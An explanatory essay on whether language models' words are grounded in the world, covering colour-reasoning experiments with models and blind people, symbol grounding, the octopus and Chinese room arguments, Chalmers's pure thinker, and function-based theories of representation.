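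People can make up for missing facts by reasoning about causes, as the blind participants did when they considered what a publisher wanted. We don't yet know whether language models do the same. Hauptman and colleagues think it plausible that GPT-4 imitates the results of such reasoning by drawing on its much larger memory. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, argue that language condenses what generations of people have learned about the world, so a powerful enough learner could recover many of the causal structures behind human thought from it. The colour estimates fit both views, since a model could have read that children's books are colourful or worked it out. Objects that no one has written about would be a better test. Researchers could give a model the invented gems and gadgets from Kim's study, with new names and purposes, and see whether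 its answer changes when only the maker's aim does.

Blind people draw on much more than the words they hear, so their knowledge of colour doesn't prove that text is enough for a machine. For the same reason, a model's failure to learn something from text doesn't show that a person couldn't learn it from conversation.

### Describing colour-blindness and showing it

In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researcher Guilbeault doubts that more text alone would make models much better at reasoning about colour, since GPT-3.5 had already learned from nearly the whole internet. Guilbeault suggests that images, video or sensor data might help. The leading models are now multimodal, so experiments with text-only models don't describe the best current systems, but they are useful because they isolate one possible source of a model's knowledge.

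Researchers can also give the same multimodal model information about a way of seeing, either as a description or as an image, and compare the results. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) used a standard colour-vision test in which a viewer arranges 15 coloured caps in order of hue. People with normal colour vision arrange them in a smooth circle. Colour-blind people mix up certain hues, so their order cuts across the circle in a direction that depends on which type of cone they lack.

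Leading vision-language models arranged the caps as people with normal colour vision do. The researchers then told the models to answer as someone with a named type of colour-blindness and said which cone was missing. For people who lack the cones for long wavelengths, models scored as low as 2 and 7 out of 20, usually because they gave the order typical of people who lack the cones for medium wavelengths. When the researchers instead gave no description and changed the colours in the image to match what each type of viewer sees, the models produced the right pattern in 54 to 59 of 60 trials.

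## Does meaning require grounding in the senses?

A language model that has learned about colour only from text can use the word "red" correctly in most sentences. But the word may be about a colour only for the people who read the model's output, and not for the model itself. On one long-standing view, a system's words can't be about anything unless at least some of them connect to the world through its senses.

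### A dictionary, a room and an octopus

In 1990, Stevan Harnad named the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how a system's symbols could have a meaning of their own. If someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, every definition leads only to more Chinese words. A Chinese speaker could interpret the symbols, but their meaning would then be "just parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as Harnad put it (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

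*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that the regress stops once a reader knows enough of the words by other means. A tiny dictionary shows how few may be needed:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| scarlet | bright red |
| red | the colour of blood |
| blood | a red liquid |

A dictionary reader who understands "bright", "colour" and "liquid" still goes in a circle, because "red" is defined using "blood" and "blood" using "red". Learning either word outside the dictionary breaks the circle. Someone who has seen red things can work out the rest from the definitions. So can someone who has felt and smelled blood but never seen it, though that person knows red only as the colour of a familiar liquid.

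According to the 2008 paper, the first words almost certainly get their meaning from the ability to use sensing and action to pick out the things they refer to. Harnad originally made a similar proposal, to connect symbols to copies of the patterns that objects produce on a system's sensors and to representations of the features that members of a category share. A system that had grounded "horse" and "stripes" this way could learn "zebra" from a description. Harnad therefore requires sensory contact for only some words.

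He had built on an earlier thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In the *Chinese room*, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for exchanging Chinese symbols and produces replies that seem sensible to a Chinese speaker outside. *Language Writ Large* (2024), in which Harnad discusses language models, explains that a program consists of the same steps whatever carries them out, so if running it were enough for understanding, the person in the room would understand Chinese.

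However, Searle's argument can't show that meaning requires senses. He thought that attaching cameras and microphones to the room would supply "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts it. If he was right, a robot with a camera is no closer to understanding meaning than a text-only model is.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) devised a version for language models, which Coelho Mollo and Millière retell. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Its replies may fit the conversation, but it has no idea that one of the signals stands for coconuts.

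Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when someone asked about an unfamiliar task, such as building a coconut catapult. Language models now often answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose that the octopus might never be caught. The argument then depends on the intuition that its messages mean nothing to it, however good they are.

The octopus has more information than the dictionary's reader, because people's messages reflect what happens to them. Messages about storms may often precede messages about fallen coconuts, since storms knock coconuts down. Coelho Mollo and Millière give a similar example from ordinary language, where the order of clauses tends to follow the order of events. The octopus could therefore learn much about how events on the islands are related. Whether its signals would be about storms and coconuts is still disputed.

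### A thinker without senses

Chalmers rejects the assumption that thinking requires senses. His argument has four steps:

1. A being could think without ever having had any senses.
2. It could have logical, mathematical and causal concepts.
3. If it could also use language, it could refer to particular things through a community of speakers.
4. It would still grasp concepts such as red only partly.

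In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created floating in space, with his vision covered and his limbs apart, who senses nothing but still knows that he exists. This man has senses he isn't using, whereas Chalmers imagines a *pure thinker* that has never had any senses or even mental images, and that begins by judging that one plus one is two. Chalmers argues that because such a being is conceivable, it is possible unless something rules it out.

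If all thinking turned out to depend on a hidden process that needs senses, a thinker without senses would be doing something that only resembles thinking. Chalmers finds no good candidate for such a process. Some researchers, including Lawrence Barsalou, hold that even abstract human concepts have a sensory basis, but Barsalou allows that AI systems might have concepts without one.

Conceivability is weak evidence here, because people can conceive of impossible things. For example, they could once conceive of water without hydrogen. Chalmers also thinks that a human born without any senses, including those of the body, would very likely never develop thought. The argument is best taken as a challenge to explain why senses are necessary, and so far nobody has given a convincing answer that covers all possible thinkers.

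Logical concepts are the strongest support for the second step. The word "and" gets its meaning from its role in reasoning: from "A and B" we can conclude A and also B, and from A together with B we can conclude "A and B". Contact with the environment would add nothing to this meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that structure may be enough for words like this. Arithmetic seems similar, but geometry is a harder case because the ordinary idea of space may depend on perceiving it.

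The case that a being could have a concept of causation without observing or acting is weaker than Chalmers suggests. Something must make the concept about causes rather than about things that merely follow one another. The being's own reasoning might provide this if it can notice one thought leading to another, which Chalmers considers possible. A pure thinker that can't observe its own thoughts would have more difficulty.

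### Borrowing reference from other people

Chalmers's third step depends on two ideas from the philosophy of language. One is *deference*, in which a speaker relies on others to settle what a word refers to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell elms from beeches, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other English speakers could tell them apart. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about enriched uranium, which most people can talk about without having been near it.

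The other idea comes from Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a different chemical that looks and tastes like H₂O. Before modern chemistry, nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Putnam argued that "water" still referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids the speakers' word was connected to.

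According to Chalmers, a pure thinker that exchanged text with people could refer in both these ways. After reading that Obama was president and comes from Hawaii, it could think about Obama, because the name's history leads back to him. Two physically identical thinkers of this kind, one on each planet, would refer to different liquids by "water", even though representational similarity analysis (RSA) would give their internal states a correlation of 1.

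Chalmers's reply is weakest on how a system joins the chain of speakers. A parrot that repeats "Obama" isn't talking about anyone. In Saul Kripke's account of names, a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the previous speaker did. If the octopus only continues patterns of signals, it has no such intention. The reply therefore works for a system that already thinks, and Chalmers doesn't claim that language models do. He removes one objection to the idea that they think about Obama, but he doesn't show that the idea is true.

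Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further in *Going Whole Hog*, objecting that Bender and Koller demand too much by expecting a speaker to be able to pick out a word's referent. In an example of Kripke's, someone whose beliefs about the logician Gödel are all mistaken can still refer to him by name. They also regard training on text as causal contact with the world, because the text is full of expressions that refer to real things.

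Those points are sound, but their main argument is weaker. Cappelen and Dever observe that ChatGPT tells people that Paris is the capital of France. They conclude that it can talk about Paris and must therefore meet whatever conditions grounding imposes. In their view, billions of real conversations count for far more than anyone's reaction to a story about an octopus. But the people on the islands would also be convinced by their conversations, so being convinced can't settle whether the octopus means anything. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), which argues that chatbots produce meaningful language, accepts that people's judgments about them reflect a tendency to see them as human.

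### What Mary lacks

For the fourth step, Chalmers compares a thinker whose only input is language to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour and colour vision but has never seen red. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like.

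Inside the room, Mary can use the word "red" knowledgeably. She defers to people who have seen red, and she knows how red relates to other colours. Chalmers would call this a partial grasp of the concept. Her word already refers to the same colour as everyone else's, so the part she lacks until she leaves the room is a way of thinking about that colour based on seeing it. People born blind, who can reason well about colour, seem to be in a similar position.

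Chalmers also doubts that an ideal Mary could answer any new question after leaving, because her physical knowledge would already have given her the answers. Real people could, since seeing a colour is much easier than calculating its effects. If Chalmers is right, a test scored only on correct answers could never show whether an ideal machine had the sensory part of the concept.

### What structure and causes leave open

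Chalmers expects a thinker without senses to know the world mostly through its structure, meaning how things are related. In 1927, Bertrand Russell argued similarly that people know only the structure of the physical world beyond their experience. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing.

Suppose a system has three states, *a*, *b* and *c*, and one relation holds between *a* and *b* but not between any other two. Red, orange and blue fit this pattern if the relation is being similar in colour. The Moon, a spoon and Belgium also fit it if we define a relation that holds only between the Moon and the spoon. In mathematics, any list of pairs counts as a relation, so a suitable one always exists if there are enough things. To claim that some relation in the world has this structure is therefore to claim only that the world contains at least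 three things. Russell accepted this objection in a letter to Newman.

Chalmers can partly avoid Newman's objection. His pure thinker could suppose that laws of nature connect certain quantities, which excludes relations that are only arbitrary lists. But then the thinker's concepts of law and cause must get their meaning from something other than structure, or the objection applies to them too.

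Comparisons such as RSA still have value despite the objection, because researchers who know which sample caused each state can connect the structure to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise hold that a match between a language model's colour terms and real colours can help to ground those terms, but only together with other connections.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use an objection by Jerry Fodor to show why causes alone can't explain a state's content. Suppose dogs activate a certain state, but a horse in poor light sometimes does too. If the state is about whatever activates it, it is about dogs or badly lit horses, so it is correct when the horse appears, and the system can never make a mistake. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem* because the content becomes a list joined by "or".

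A second difficulty is that a brain state caused by a dog has other causes too. The dog reflects light, which forms an image on the retina, and the light and the image also cause the state. Causes alone therefore don't explain why the state is about the dog.

### What a state is for

The philosophers Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and Nicholas Shea answer Fodor by appealing to function. A heart that stops beating still has the function of pumping blood, because hearts exist in their present form as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Likewise, a state can have the function of indicating dogs even when something else triggers it. If an animal evolved or learned to use the state because doing so helped it deal with dogs, the state represents a dog, so it is wrong when a horse activates it.

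A state's function doesn't always determine exactly what the state represents. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. Its visual state could be said to represent flies, because flies fed the frog's ancestors, or small dark things, because the frog's eye responds to those. Millikan stresses what the rest of the animal needs from the state to succeed, which suggests that it represents food. Theories that stress what the state detects tend to imply that it represents small dark things.

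Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment poses another problem. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact copy of a living person. If content depends on evolutionary history, none of Swampman's states are about anything, although he behaves just like the original. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they could acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from success and failure. This makes Shea's theory easier to apply to artificial networks, which have a training history but no evolutionary history.

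Landau and Keren apply these ideas to the claim that networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. If an image network and a language network both place a dog near a wolf, their states might be about dogs, or about how people photograph dogs or when people write "dog". To find out, researchers would have to identify the relevant states, learn how later stages use them, and show how they contribute to success or failure at a task. VGG-16's apparent animal dimension, which responded strongly to cages and mesh, shows how misleading similarity can be without such tests.

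Landau and Keren find further support in the work of Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger networks can appear to agree by chance. This support is less convincing than their main argument, because correcting for chance shows whether two networks really agree, whereas Fodor's problem concerns what their states are about even if they do. The main argument doesn't need this support. It concludes only that convergence alone doesn't establish that networks share content, though they might.

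### Grounding a network's vectors

Language models compute with *vectors*, or lists of numbers, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call their version of Harnad's question the vector grounding problem. To show why linking words to inner pictures wouldn't solve it, they imagine a *sensorigraph*, a brain implant that records everything a person senses and every movement they make. In their scenario, engineers train a network on recordings from millions of people, and it learns to predict the next few seconds of any recording.

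This network would connect the word "cup" to the look, feel and weight of cups as richly as any human brain does. But it would have learned only from records of other people's contact with cups, with no contact of its own. A text-only model also learns only from such records, though poorer ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the two differ only in degree, and that sensory data alone doesn't make a network's states about anything.

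They propose two conditions instead. A state must carry information about a thing because it is causally connected to that thing, possibly through other people's words. It must also have acquired, through learning or selection, a function that depends on how the world is. Predicting the next word doesn't obviously provide such a function, because a false sentence can be the right prediction if someone wrote it.

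Later training may give a model the function of describing the world correctly. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rank a model's answers by criteria that usually include truthfulness. A second program learns to predict these rankings, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers that this program scores highly. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the model then has that function, so a false statement about cups is a failure even if many people have written it.

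By the same reasoning, CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, may not be grounded even though it receives images. Connecting a language model to a robot doesn't help either if the robot's successes and failures never affect the model's training. However, when an agent in a virtual room looks at an object, receives its name ("dax") as text, and later earns a reward for picking up the right one, its word has the function of referring to that object.

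Human feedback raises a version of the disjunction problem too. People reward what they believe, so a false statement that everyone believes earns the same reward as a true one. It is therefore unclear whether training gives the model the function of producing true answers or answers that people accept. The function is less ambiguous when rewards depend on a physical result, such as whether a robot picked up the right cup.

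Coelho Mollo and Millière's verdict on CLIP also seems too harsh. They suggest that a model trained only to predict text might acquire a function concerning a game's rules, because it needs the rules to predict the moves well. By the same reasoning, CLIP may need to represent cups to match pictures of them with the right captions. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that the grounding that matters is a connection to things in the world, but argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

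### A radar, an eye and a post

Suppose that a robot with radar and a person with ordinary sight cross the same car park, and both steer around the same steel post. A strong echo from three metres ahead puts the robot in state R, and light from the post puts the person in state E. Each state also has its own false alarms. A metal drain cover sometimes triggers R, and a shadow at dusk sometimes triggers E. The theories disagree about whether R and E represent the same thing:

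| Theory | What R and E represent | The same thing? |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad's sensory grounding | Whatever each system can pick out through its sensors | Yes for steel posts, but perhaps not for wooden ones, which return a weaker echo |
| Structure alone | Nothing definite, because many sets of things fit any pattern | No answer |
| Causes alone | R: a post or a drain cover. E: a post or a shadow | No |
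| Function | An obstacle ahead, if both systems learned or evolved to use the state to avoid collisions | Yes |
| Deference | Posts, if both systems properly use the word "post" as other speakers do | Yes for the word, but no answer for R and E |

Function gives the most convincing account of content because it explains mistakes. When a robot swerves around a drain cover and a person swerves around a shadow, both make the same kind of mistake by treating something harmless as an obstacle. Their sensors affect when the errors happen but not what counts as an error. If content depended on causes alone, neither would have made a mistake.

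But the answer depends on the systems' histories. If engineers had trained the robot to collect scrap metal, the same echo might produce a state that represents metal, and the robot would then be representing the drain cover correctly. A robot that came together by accident, like Swampman, would have no settled content until it began to learn.

Two systems can share one representation without sharing a whole concept. The robot could represent an obstacle at the right place without representing that posts hold up fences or that someone put this one there. The robot and the person might also differ in which obstacles they treat as similar. The robot might group the post with a metal bin because of their echoes, while the person finds it more like a young tree.

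### Content unlike ours

The robot's state might also fit no ordinary human concept. Suppose the robot uses R both to avoid obstacles and to find its position on a map of strong, fixed echoes. R's category then includes steel posts, parked cars and drain covers, but not wooden posts. A drain cover would be a useful landmark, so calling it a false alarm would impose the human category on the robot.

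In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) take seriously the possibility that machines have content that people lack. In one of their examples, life expectancy is falling in a community, and a program searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else for the cause. It identifies a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent weather system. Humans may have no concept that covers exactly these cases.

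People could still learn something from such a machine. They might look for the closest human concept, or for a part of the machine's content that humans share. They could also invent a word, such as "gloobish". If "gloobish" just means "whatever the machine detects when its red light flashes", people can use the word without understanding what the machine has found. For the word to have the machine's own content, it would have to stand in the right relation to that content, and Cappelen and Dever don't think people yet know what that relation is.

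Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, separates three possibilities that Cappelen and Dever discuss together:

- The machine sorts things into odd categories. Nelson Goodman's "grue" is the classic example: it applies to things that are green and observed before a certain date, and to things that are blue and not observed before then.
- The machine's sentences have parts that are neither names nor descriptions, nor anything else that human grammar contains.
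- The machine uses something other than sentences that can be true or false.

Eklund regards only the last two as truly alien, because a strange category is still a category. By that standard, the robot's category of strong, fixed echoes is merely unfamiliar, and a radar engineer could learn it quickly. Eklund thinks the stranger kinds of language are possible too, but objects that Cappelen and Dever don't ask whether they are.

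Evidence from real machines is suggestive at most. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever describe an experiment in which GPT-4 generated explanations of what activates individual units in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. One unit seemed to respond to expressions of certainty, but also to "police". Another seemed to be associated with truth, skin or sun. Only a small fraction of the explanations captured much of a unit's behaviour.

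Cappelen and Dever warn that this doesn't directly show alien content. A single unit can take part in several ordinary representations, and GPT-4 may have explained some units badly. The unshared dimensions that Mahner, Lam and colleagues found in vision models are better candidates for alien content, because people couldn't interpret most of them, yet they affected the models' similarities about as much as the shared ones. But a function theorist would accept that a dimension represents something only if researchers showed that it helps a model succeed at something.

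### Same reference, different experience

None of the theories in the table requires two systems to have the same experience. The person sees the post and the robot may experience nothing, but both can represent an obstacle in the same place. Similarly, two people whose colour experiences were inverted relative to each other would both use "red" for the colour of tomatoes. Conversely, what people call "water" presumably looks and tastes the same on Earth and Twin Earth, but the word refers to a different liquid on each.

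Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some models' states can be about things, not that the models understand or experience them. Cells in the first visual area of the brain, for example, represent edges, but nobody supposes they understand what an edge is.

Chalmers asks whether a text-only model could have the sensory part of a concept if a multimodal model could. A computer stores a photograph of a tomato as numbers, which someone could write out as text. A powerful enough text-only model might process that text as well as a multimodal model processes the image file. If the multimodal model could experience red, it is hard to see why the text-only model could not. Chalmers considers three answers: neither model can have sensory experiences or concepts, both can, or only the multimodal one can because images and text play different roles in its processing. He tentatively favours the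 view that both can, at least when the text-only model processes a suitable translation of an image.

That view would make the file format much less important, but ordinary writing about tomatoes still wouldn't be equivalent to a picture. The list of numbers records the light that reached a camera at each point, whereas a sentence such as "the tomato was red" leaves out nearly all of that information.
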